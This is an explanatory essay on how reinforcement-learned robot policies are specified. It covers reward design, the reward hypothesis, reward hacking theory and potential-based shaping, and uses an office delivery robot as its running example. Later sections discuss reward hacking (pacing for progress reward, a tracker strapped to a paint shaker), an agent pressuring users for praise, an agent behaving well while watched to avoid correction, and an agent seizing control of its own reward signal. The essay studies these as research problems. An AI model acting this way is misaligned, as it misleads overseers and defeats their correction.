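# Why robot policies learned by reinforcement learning are hard to specify

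## What a reinforcement-learned robot policy is

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores what has just happened, and shifts towards actions that bring in more reward over time. In robotics, RL produces a policy, which is a rule that turns the robot's observations into actions. The policy here is a neural network. RL has become the main learning-based way of making legged robots walk, and training usually happens in simulation, where a fall can't damage the robot.

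When an engineer programs a robot by hand, a colleague can read the instructions. A trained network is a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell just by reading them what the robot will do in a situation its developers never tried.

A four-legged robot might deliver parcels in an office building. Its developers train it in simulation on single deliveries. Each trial, or episode, begins with an address and a parcel on the robot's back, and ends when the robot delivers the parcel or has walked 400 metres. The developers then freeze the neural network that controls the robot, copy it onto the real robot and put the robot to work among people.

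### States, actions and reward

The usual mathematical frame for such a problem is the Markov decision process. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, use it to train a Unitree Go1, a commercial quadruped that makes a good stand-in for the delivery robot. The process has five parts:

- The states $S$. A state describes the whole situation at one instant: where the robot is, how fast each joint is turning, which doors are open, who is standing in the corridor.
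- The actions $A$, from which the robot takes one at each time step.
- The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$: how likely state $s'$ is to follow when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier.
- The reward function $R(s, a)$, a formula that scores each step during training.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

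A robot never has access to the whole state, only to observations from its sensors. The Go1 policy receives 48 numbers at each step: the body's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity, the velocity the user commands, the positions and velocities of the twelve joints, and the policy's own previous action. It receives no camera images, so a person in the way can influence it only by physical contact. The action is a target position for each joint. A delivery robot also needs at least a camera and an address, but its policy still takes in observations and outputs actions.

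A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state (on a real robot, for each observation). Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of all rewards to come:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

Developers decide how far ahead consequences count when they choose the discount factor, $\gamma$. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz set $\gamma$ at 0.99 and let the policy act every 0.02 seconds. A reward one second away then counts for about 60% of its full value, a reward ten seconds away for less than 1%, and a reward at the end of a three-minute delivery for practically nothing. This suits balance, where consequences arrive quickly. For deliveries, the developers have to raise $\gamma$ or let a second, slower policy choose the route while the fast one moves the legs.

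Training relies mainly on two expected returns. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the robot follows policy $\pi$ from then on. $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return if the robot first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The difference $Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$, called the advantage, is how much better the action is than what the policy does on average. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a walking robot, so the agent learns an estimate of $V^\pi$, called its value function.

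### One step of learning

Robot training commonly uses an actor-critic method, which trains two networks together, the policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic). An actor could learn from whole episodes without a critic, but the estimated direction of improvement would then vary with chance events in each episode, as *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) explains. The critic reduces this variation.

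*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the update in its simplest form. The robot is in state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$, receives reward $r_{t+1}$ and arrives in state $s_{t+1}$. The agent compares what the critic expected with what now seems to be on the way:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The critic then corrects its estimate, and the actor changes its weights $\theta$:

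$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha_c\, \delta_t$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha_a\, \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The two $\alpha$s are learning rates. The gradient in the last line points in the direction that increases the probability of the chosen action, so the update makes that action more likely when $\delta_t$ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

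Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for each delivery and reaches a junction that the critic rates at 0.60. The robot turns left, receives a reward of $-0.01$ for the energy it uses, and enters a corridor rated at 0.70. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error is $-0.01 + 0.693 - 0.60 = 0.083$. With $\alpha_c = 0.1$, the junction's rating rises to about 0.608, and left turns there become slightly more likely. If the corridor had been rated at 0.40, the error would have been $-0.214$ and left turns would have become less likely. The actor receives the same number whether the corridor is rated higher because it is shorter or because the simulator happens to leave its doors open.

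Training repeats this on a large scale. *MorFiC* (2026) reports runs with 4,096 simulated quadrupeds in parallel and 400 million time steps, which took about two hours on a laptop's graphics processor. That is at least 23 days of simulated movement. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gathers many steps before each change to the policy and keeps the new policy close to the old one. After training, the robot needs only the actor, not the critic or the reward function, so normally nothing on the working robot computes a reward. On the Go1, the actor has three layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, which works out at about 191,000 adjustable numbers.

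### What a policy inherits from people

In its purest form, RL starts an agent with random weights and trains it only on a reward, without examples or hints. People still choose the body, the sensors and the reward, but the agent has to discover every behavior for itself. Programs that learn board games come closest to this. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learned by playing against itself, and Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, credit it with fundamentally new strategies in both games. Unlike a board game, an office has no exact rules or unambiguous winner. A robot whose legs move at random will also practically never deliver a parcel, so a reward for delivery alone would give it nothing to learn from.

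Roboticists therefore help. A mostly-pure RL agent still owes its behaviour chiefly to its own trials, with little or no learning from human examples, but people build the simulator, write the reward terms and arrange the lessons. The Go1 policy is of this kind. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz gave it no demonstrations. They wrote five reward terms and fourteen penalties, of which these are a sample:

| Term | What it scores | Weight |
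|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity | Closeness to the commanded speed | 5 |
| Gait | Feet touching the ground in the intended rhythm | 10 |
| Foot clearance | Lifting the feet about 8 centimetres | 5 |
| Action smoothness | Change from the previous action | −1.5 |
| Thigh contact | Thighs touching something | −10 |
| Joint position limit | A joint at the end of its range | −100 |

The terms have different units, so their weights can't be compared directly, but only two of the nineteen terms measure how well the robot follows the commanded velocity. Much of the rest describes how a good walk should look. Some terms address problems from earlier attempts. For example, the designers included the large joint-limit penalty because previous policies had driven joints to their limits for a single time step. They also made the terrain harder as the robot improved, pushed the robot every 10 to 15 seconds,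 and varied friction and mass to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. After about three hours of training, the policy walked on the real Go1 and recovered from three kicks of increasing force.

Weights like these usually come from trial and error rather than theory. *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (2026) lists weights "obtained from iteration", which means training a policy, looking at the result and adjusting the formula. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that rewards for humanoids have often had more than 20 terms. They used fewer than ten and trained a walking policy in 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Even their short list includes terms for an upright torso, a default pose and feet that do not cross.

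Humanoid training often adds recorded human movement. For *HuMiT* (2026), the developers fitted clips of people moving to the robot's joints and then rewarded the policy for staying close to the result:

$$r_{\text{track}} = \sum_i w_i \exp\left(-\frac{e_i}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

Each $e_i$ is one kind of error, such as error in the position or orientation of a body part, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\sigma_i$ sets how much error the formula tolerates. The recording of a person determines what the movement looks like, and the policy learns by trial and error which motor commands produce it. The reward also uses the full reference motion, while the policy observes only a compact version of it, so a reward can depend on things the policy cannot sense.

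*MimicAll* (2026) fitted 64 recordings to 4,096 variants of humanoid bodies, producing about 262,000 training trajectories for a single policy. After further training, that policy followed its reference for thirty seconds in 98.3% of tests on bodies from training and 93.5% on new variants from the same families. Human motion data are still scarce and expensive, so *FORGE* (2026) generates reference motions from simplified physics instead. The same methods are also used for handling objects. In *ResMimic* (2025), a policy first learns to track human motion and then learns a correction for the object that the robot is carrying or moving. Work on object handling with robot hands goes back further, and Silver and Sutton count the Rubik's cube among the earlier successes of RL in simulators. These agents are borderline cases of "mostly pure", because human examples influence them only through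 the reward but still shape nearly everything that an onlooker would notice.

Other developers first train a policy to imitate humans and then tune it with reward. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example from a video game. The researchers trained a network to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, with camera images as input and controller presses as output. Placed at the start of a map, the network reached one of three exits 56% of the time, while an agent acting at random never did. Further imitation of 300 selected examples raised the figure to 89%. The researchers then used RL to make the agent favour one of the exits it could already reach. In robotics, the corresponding starting point is a vision-language-action model, a network that has learned from images, text and recorded demonstrations and that outputs robot actions.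 Developers can then tune this model by RL.

A delivery robot built in this way might hold back at a doorway because the people in its recordings did so, even though no reward term concerns doorways. It might also pick up habits that nobody wanted, and Jelley and colleagues warn that recordings of general play include novices and malicious players. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) describes how pre-training turns an observed human act directly into a tendency to act the same way. An RL agent that sees someone queueing learns that queueing is possible and what it leads to, but acquires no inclination to queue unless its reward favours queueing. The humanoids that track human motion fit this account, because they copy people only where their designers reward copying.

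### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton want agents to rely less on human data. They argue that imitation can bring a system to human competence in many tasks but probably not far past it, and that the supply of human data good enough to improve a strong system is running out. An agent's own experience, by contrast, improves as the agent does. They also argue that rewards should come from measured outcomes, such as exam results or energy consumption, because when people judge an action before its consequences are known, the agent cannot discover strategies that those people undervalue.

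Silver and Sutton's evidence comes mostly from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. However, it did start from human examples, and it received exact feedback from the proof checker, which is not available in an office building. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier game-playing agents never moved beyond closed problems with one precise reward to the open-ended world. They suggest using a neural network as the reward function, which would combine measured signals according to the user's goal and adapt to the user's feedback. Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will consist of RL agents, but strongly disputes that this proposal, or any other known method, would give those agents the goals their designers intend.

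Silver and Sutton have since founded companies based on the idea. Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London, where he wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised 1.1 billion dollars in its first funding round, in April 2026, at a valuation of 5 billion. Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern RL, left Keen Technologies in July 2026 to start Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

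Sutton and Javed's argument also counts against how most of the robots above learn. In an interview on Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they defend a "big world hypothesis" that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating its approximations. The Go1 policy learned in a simulator and then stopped. Its recovery from the kicks is decent evidence that simulators are good enough for walking. A building full of people is much harder to simulate, so the hypothesis is more convincing there.

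### What a full specification would answer

A specification states precisely which behaviour is acceptable, so that someone can check a policy against it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example set in an office building. The robot must keep visiting two offices forever, must never enter the conference room while it is busy, and must eventually visit the break room. One line of temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time, expresses all of this. Manganaris and colleagues argue that reward functions and demonstrations cannot define such requirements as concisely and come with no guarantees.

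The developers of the delivery robot have written no such line. They have a reward formula, a simulator, and results from single deliveries of at most 400 metres. A full specification would have to answer four questions about the machine that they then let loose in the building:

1. What is the robot after? Training rewarded deliveries, but a policy that steers for the address and a policy that steers for open doors could have earned the same reward if, in the simulator, open doors always led to the address.
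2. What will it not do? A penalty for bumping into someone sets a price on the collision, and a policy that maximises reward may find the price worth paying.
3. Where does its behaviour end up? Every training episode stopped after a delivery or 400 metres, while the real robot may work for years, either with fixed weights or with weights that go on changing as it learns.
4. What can anyone prove about it? A proof has to cover the network and its surroundings together, and the surroundings include people, whose movements the developers can only describe by assumption.

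## What a reward function can and cannot say

Before training starts, the developers of the delivery robot have to turn what they want into a formula that produces one number per step. According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, this is always possible, because everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If the hypothesis is true, a robot that behaves badly under one reward function only needs a better one, but if it is false, some requirements will not fit into any reward function.

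### When the reward hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, turned the hypothesis into a theorem. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Because neither the robot nor the building is fully predictable, the preference also has to cover lotteries, which yield different histories with different probabilities. A reward function expresses the goal if it ranks policies in the same order as the preference does. Such a reward function exists exactly when the preference obeys five axioms:

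- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, one is better or both are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than the same coin flip between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

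The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice, and they guarantee that a number $u$ can measure the worth of each whole history. A developer could then reward every step by the amount it adds to $u$, but this would take a complete record of everything the robot had done so far. The fifth axiom removes the need for a record. If $t \cdot h$ is the step $t$ followed by the history $h$, then

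$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

Here $r$ is a Markov reward function, meaning it depends only on the latest step. Nearly all RL uses such rewards.

Some ordinary goals violate the axioms. Suppose the developers want as many deliveries per shift as possible, with at most one expected collision. Plan A makes 20 deliveries without a collision, and plan B makes 30 with two. The developers prefer A because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides each morning whether the robot works. Plan B then averages 15 deliveries and one collision, which is within the limit, while plan A averages 10 deliveries. The developers now prefer B. This switch violates independence, so no reward function matches their preferences. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that goals with such limits do not always fit the definition of a goal that they use.

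### Tasks that no reward function expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already found simpler counterexamples in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). In one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward function expresses the task if exactly those policies are optimal. In one counterexample, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

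The delivery robot could face a similar rule that it must keep to the same side, left or right, in every corridor. If a Markov reward makes both consistent policies optimal, then left and right are both optimal in each corridor, so every mixture is optimal too. No Markov reward can therefore favour only the consistent policies. The developers can get around this by recording in the state which side the robot chose first. Bowling and colleagues point to later work by Abel's group that resolves this type of counterexample in the same way.

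Given a small environment and a task, Abel and colleagues can compute a suitable reward function or show that none exists. They ran this test on random tasks in environments with a few states, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward function. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both. This matters to developers who write a reward for a simulator and want the robot to behave the same way in a building.

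How serious these limits are depends on what "expressing a task" means. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the hypothesis is trivially true if the goal is to follow one fixed deterministic policy, because the reward can be +1 whenever the agent takes that policy's action and −1 otherwise. But developers who knew the right action in every state would not need RL. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter definition, in which the reward function must rank all policies correctly. Their reason is that training on a realistic robot problem rarely finds the best policy, so the result depends on how the reward function ranks the imperfect ones. They examine three kinds of task.

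In a multi-objective task, the agent has to balance several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward function can reproduce the desired ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards. Neither "avoid injuries first, and use deliveries only to break ties" nor "judge each policy by its worst score" is a weighted sum.

In a risk-sensitive task, a policy that reliably earns 5 may be preferable to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, even though the gamble has the higher expected return, at 5.5. Economists model this caution by applying a concave function to the payoff, so that each further unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate show that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, switching to a different Markov reward cannot transform the return in this way. If the new reward keeps the order of trajectories, it can only rescale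 the return and add a constant. This is because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on what the agent has already earned, which a Markov reward ignores. The proof covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, so there are exceptions in particular environments where many sequences are impossible. Including the reward earned so far in the state can also help.

Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it concerns what the robot could do, such as "always be able to get back to the charging station". For one known building, the developers could list every state from which the robot can return and penalise all the others, but the list would be wrong in a building whose doors lock differently. Skalse and Abate prove that modal tasks in general have a suitable reward function for each environment but no single one that works for all of them.

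These results limit what a single reward can express, but not necessarily what an agent can learn, since specialised learning algorithms exist for all three kinds of task.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object to treating the reward hypothesis as a default. They accept the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, but warn that writing a reward function forces the goal to obey all five axioms, so designers should ask whether it ought to. They doubt completeness most, because it requires any two options to be comparable, and some values, such as happiness and justice, may have no common measure. They recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals.

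The developers face a smaller version of this problem when they have to decide how many late parcels are as bad as one scuffed wall. The robot must act anyway, and whatever it does implies some trade-off in the cases it meets. But a reward function also sets the trade-off for cases that the developers never considered.

### Reward hacking

Even when a good reward function exists, the developers may write a different one. Suppose they reward progress as well as delivery, so that an untrained robot has something to learn from. Delivery pays 1, each metre closer to the address pays 0.1, and moving away costs nothing. The address is 40 metres away, and the episode ends with the delivery or after 400 metres. Without discounting, the totals are as follows:

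| Behaviour | Metres closer | Metres away | Total if moving away is free | Total if each metre away costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct delivery | 40 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Pacing, no delivery | 200 | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| Pacing, then delivery at the limit | 220 | 180 | 23 | 5 |

Under the original formula, a direct delivery gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, while pacing back and forth for 400 metres gives 20. The highest reward comes from pacing for 360 metres and then delivering the parcel. Subtracting 0.1 for each metre the robot moves away from its destination removes the gain from pacing. In a similar, well-known case from 2016, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

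Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of such failures. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the developers want, from the proxy, which is the formula the agent trains on. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

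$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if no switch from one policy to another raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. In the example, if the developers care only about the delivery, switching from direct delivery to pacing raises the proxy return from 5 to 20 and lowers the true return from 1 to 0.

Unhackable proxies turn out to be very rare. If the agent may follow any stochastic policy, meaning any policy that chooses actions with certain probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant, so that all policies earn the same, or if both rank all policies identically. The proof uses the fact that expected return is a sum over states and actions, in which each reward is multiplied by how often the policy collects it:

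$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a)$$

The visit count $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its reward, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of visit counts along which the return rises. If two reward functions have different directions and every small change in the visit counts is possible, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other.

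A proxy reward can become hackable when a robot is allowed to act at random. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, at 1 each. Skalse and colleagues show that this proxy is unhackable if the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it. With randomness, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one, which makes it hackable. Cleaning only the attic gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the kitchen every day and the bedroom on 90% of days gives an average proxy reward of 0.9 but a true reward of 1.9. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable even without randomness, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen.

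If the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition on visit counts as a correction. The visit counts of two policies always lie on a line, and any proxy that distinguishes between the two policies either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. The deterministic policies of a finite environment form a finite set, so the same result applies to them. Limiting the agent to policies that score well on the proxy, or to almost deterministic ones, does not help. For infinite sets that leave no room for small changes in every direction, whether such a proxy exists varies from case to case.

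Neither result applies exactly to a delivery robot. Its network's weights vary continuously, so its policies do not form a short list, and the theorems assume finitely many states and actions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and argues that a definition should set a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. Skalse and colleagues concede that a single misranked pair is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never find the policies involved. Their result shows that hacking is possible under almost any proxy, but not how likely it is. They advise developers to use a reward function as a tool for producing a policy and then to test that policy before deployment.

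### Adding hints without changing the task

The charge for moving away is a case of a general method. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards that guide an agent towards success. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses of the wrong form. The safe form uses a potential $\Phi$, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the bonus is

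$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding such a bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change to the reward, except rescaling it, can make a suboptimal policy look best unless the developers know more about the environment.

For the delivery robot, let $\Phi$ be −0.1 times the remaining distance in metres. Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1, and the bonus is +0.1 for each metre closer and −0.1 for each metre away. Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel:

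$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The total depends only on where the robot starts and finishes, so a robot that paces and returns to its starting point earns nothing. With discounting, a metre towards the address counts slightly more than the later metre back, and the factor $\gamma$ in the formula corrects for this.

The repair can still fail because of the 400-metre limit. A robot that always stops one metre short of the door never delivers but earns 3.9, while one that delivers half the time and otherwise ends up back at the start averages 2.5. The formula ranks them the wrong way round because episodes can end at different potentials. If the developers set the potential of every final state to zero, the bonuses add up to 4 in every episode, and only a delivery increases the total reward.

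Shaping of this kind is not hackable by this test, because the new reward ranks all policies exactly as the old one did. For the same reason, it can't fix a reward function that was wrong to begin with. Much of the reward for the Go1 quadruped doesn't have this form. Its terms for gait and foot clearance are meant to change which policy is best, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

### How engineers write rewards

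Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, devised eight simple checks for reward functions and applied them to published work on self-driving cars. They found flaws in almost all of it and warned that similar flaws might be common in rewards for other tasks. A later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), still found too little emphasis on reward design, and added that a reward function has to account for how good driving varies with region, weather and type of road.

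Developers can quickly check a reward function's weights before training by comparing the scores of different behaviors. Suppose a delivery earns 5 points and a collision loses 10. A robot that hits someone on every second delivery then scores zero, the same as a robot that never leaves its dock. If the developers find that absurd, the weights are wrong.

The title of a 2023 paper by Booth, Knox and colleagues on trial-and-error reward design names two dangers, overfitting and invalid task specifications. If the delivery robot's developers adjust weights until one training run looks right, they may have overfitted the formula to that run, its simulator and its learning algorithm. They may also judge each term separately and overlook what the terms add up to over an episode. Rewarding the robot for moving a metre closer is sensible when considering a single step, but it produced the pacing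 robot.

Developers can also compare a reward function with what people want. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well the preferences implied by a reward function match those of a person who compares different patterns of behaviour. The measure can mislead developers if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a flawed reward function and corrects it. It shows that a repaired reward is unhackable relative to just two policies, the one optimal for the repaired reward and a reference policy. This is much weaker than unhackability over all policies, but it covers a comparison that developers care about.

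Language models have begun to write some reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites systems such as RF-Agent, in which a language-model agent searches through candidate reward functions, and REvolve, which evolves candidates with the help of human feedback. They can try more formulas than an engineer could, but the result is still a reward function, with the same limits on what it can express. Rewards that a network learns from human preferences have these limits too. Skalse and Abate note that most methods for learning them fit a single Markov reward to the data, which is the wrong model for people who care about risk or refuse to trade safety for speed.

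*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. Designers choose a reward function with certain training situations in mind, so it is much better evidence about those situations than about others. The paper's agent infers which goals could have led a designer to write that function for that training environment, then plans cautiously wherever those goals disagree. For example, a robot trained without glass doors would treat its reward function as a poor guide to how it should behave around them.

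### The dispute over rewards for experience-based agents

In Silver and Sutton's proposal, the user would set the task for a reward network. If the user wanted better fitness, the network might compute a reward from heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, then correct it according to the user's satisfaction. The user's feedback is the top-level objective, and the measured signals provide a more detailed reward for pursuing it. Silver argues that such a system could avoid the outcome of the thought experiment in which an AI covers the world with paperclips, because people's distress would change the reward long before that happened.

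Byrnes replies that under each version of this reward, an agent can get more reward by doing something other than what the user wants. It can raise a step count by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent can increase it by pressuring the user to give praise. Letting users choose among many combinations of signals does not help if every combination leads to dangerous behaviour, and Byrnes compares the range of choices to a "100-dimensional snake pit". The delivery robot could have a milder version of this problem. If office workers rated each delivery, the robot could raise its average rating by neglecting the offices that rate harshly.

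Byrnes accepts that developers handle such problems well today. They watch the agent, switch it off, edit the reward and train again, as they would with a pacing robot. He expects this to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it, for example by behaving well while its developers are watching. Rewards that cover only the next hour would weaken the incentive for such plans, but the agent would also lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

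Most people find it intrinsically rewarding to be kind and to fit in, which Byrnes attributes to the brain's innate reward function. Language models inherit much of their behaviour from human text. An agent that learns mainly from its own experience has neither of these sources, so its designers would have to write a reward function that makes it care about people. Nobody knows how the brain's version works. Byrnes, who studies the question full time, says nobody has a substitute, though he thinks one probably exists.

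Byrnes's examples show that the proposed rewards are hackable, as Skalse and colleagues' theorem suggests almost any proxy would be. Whether an agent would find and use the loopholes depends on its abilities, and a robot that can only walk and carry parcels has few options. Silver and Sutton have far more capable agents in mind. Their proposal relies on user feedback to correct the reward, but such an agent could manipulate that feedback. Silver says that an enormous amount of research is still necessary. Byrnes also warns that even a reward function without loopholes would not determine the agent's goals, because a trained agent plans with its learned value function, which can diverge from the reward in new situations.

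## What it means for a trained policy to want something

Developers could not tell what their trained robot pursues from its reward function alone, even a flawless one, because the finished robot runs without that function. People may use the robot's "goal" to mean the purpose its developers had, the reward formula they wrote, the ratings its critic learned to give, or the outcomes the robot actually pursues.

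### Four meanings of "the robot's goal"

Suppose that in the simulator the doors on the way to the address always stood open, all other doors were shut, and most addresses lay in the east wing. One morning the real robot carries a parcel labelled for room 12. The recipient has moved to room 30, the door on the way to room 12 is shut, and the corridor to the kitchen is open. Each of the four "goals" can then favour a different place:

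| | What it is | What it favours that morning |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' intention | What the developers want to happen | Room 30, where the recipient now sits |
| Reward function | The formula that scored each step during training | Room 12, the address on the label |
| Value function | The critic's learned estimate of the reward still to come | The kitchen corridor, because open doors used to precede reward |
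| Desire | Whatever in the trained agent makes it steer towards some outcomes across varied situations | The east wing, if the actor learned to head there |

The actor and the critic can learn different regularities from the same training. Only the actor runs on the working robot, so the robot goes to the east wing, as the actor learned to do.

One trip to the east wing does not show that the robot wants to go there, since it may just have a habit of turning right at the first junction. To find out, the developers would have to start it from other places, block its usual corridor and see whether it still ends up in the east wing.

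In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes uses "desire" for anything that leads an agent to choose one option over another when both are viable and under consideration. He prefers the word to "goal" because goals suggest a consistent set of future states. Desires can conflict, and they can concern how an agent acts as well as what it achieves. He also treats desires as a real part of the agent's machinery, not just a convenient way of describing its behaviour.

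### Whether the agent wants reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to control its own reward. Suppose recipients confirm each delivery by tapping a tablet, which sends the agent its reward. Everything the agent has observed then fits both the explanation that deliveries earn reward and the explanation that taps do. No observation can rule out the taps, because reward never arrives without one. An agent that plans for reward therefore has good reason to try tapping the tablet itself.

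A long enough training run should also favour a policy that follows the reward, because that policy scores higher whenever the reward and some other target conflict. But Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe an agent that learns what causes its reward and plans ahead to get more, while the delivery robot's frozen network may contain nothing that represents reward.

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. In the actor-critic update, reward changes the weights through the error $\delta$, but the Go1 policy never receives the reward as an input. A reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that computation may concern parcels, doors or the east wing. If the robot never touched the tablet during training, no update rewarded it for doing so.

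Byrnes adds a reason why an early desire can persist. Suppose the critic has learned to expect a reward of 1 whenever the robot reaches the recipient with the parcel. When the reward arrives, the prediction error is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the critic's estimates don't change. If the robot later learns that the tap causes the reward, this knowledge alone does not make taps desirable, because there is no prediction error left to attach value to them.

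This protection lasts only as long as the prediction is accurate. If some recipients forget to tap, deliveries predict reward a little less well than taps do, and the errors return. If the robot then stumbles on a way to cause taps, further training would reinforce it. Turner's argument therefore shows that an agent trained on reward does not have to seek reward, but not that it never will. Byrnes thinks that if a drive to seek reward appears, it will probably be weak, meaning that the agent would want more reward, all else being equal, but would also care about other things.

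### Desires in the value function

Byrnes thinks desires fit most naturally in the learned value function of a model-based agent. Such an agent learns to predict the consequences of its actions and picks the plan whose predicted consequences it rates highest. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, works this way. A model-based delivery robot would predict where each route leads and use its value function to choose between them.

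Byrnes compares the learning process to a "demon" that edits the agent's desires to match the reward. If the agent rates a situation at 10 and the reward is −5, the demon lowers the rating of whatever the agent was considering at that moment. The demon follows rules of thumb without knowing what caused the reward, so a robot penalized for bumping into someone beside a red sofa may come to avoid red sofas.

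The ratings can apply only to things in the agent's model of the world. If the robot's model includes rooms but not recipients, the robot can want to reach room 12 but not to get the parcel to the right person. The ratings may also conflict. A lobby can rate highly as a shortcut and poorly as a crowded place, and the robot's choice then depends on which aspect its planner considers.

An agent may not have a single set of desires. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes gives the example of a young bird learning to sing. The part of its brain that produces the song should receive more reward when the song sounds better, but the part that decides how long to practise should receive more when the song sounds worse, because a bad singer needs the practice. A delivery robot with one policy for walking and another for choosing routes would be divided in a similar way, and the two policies could steer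 towards different outcomes.

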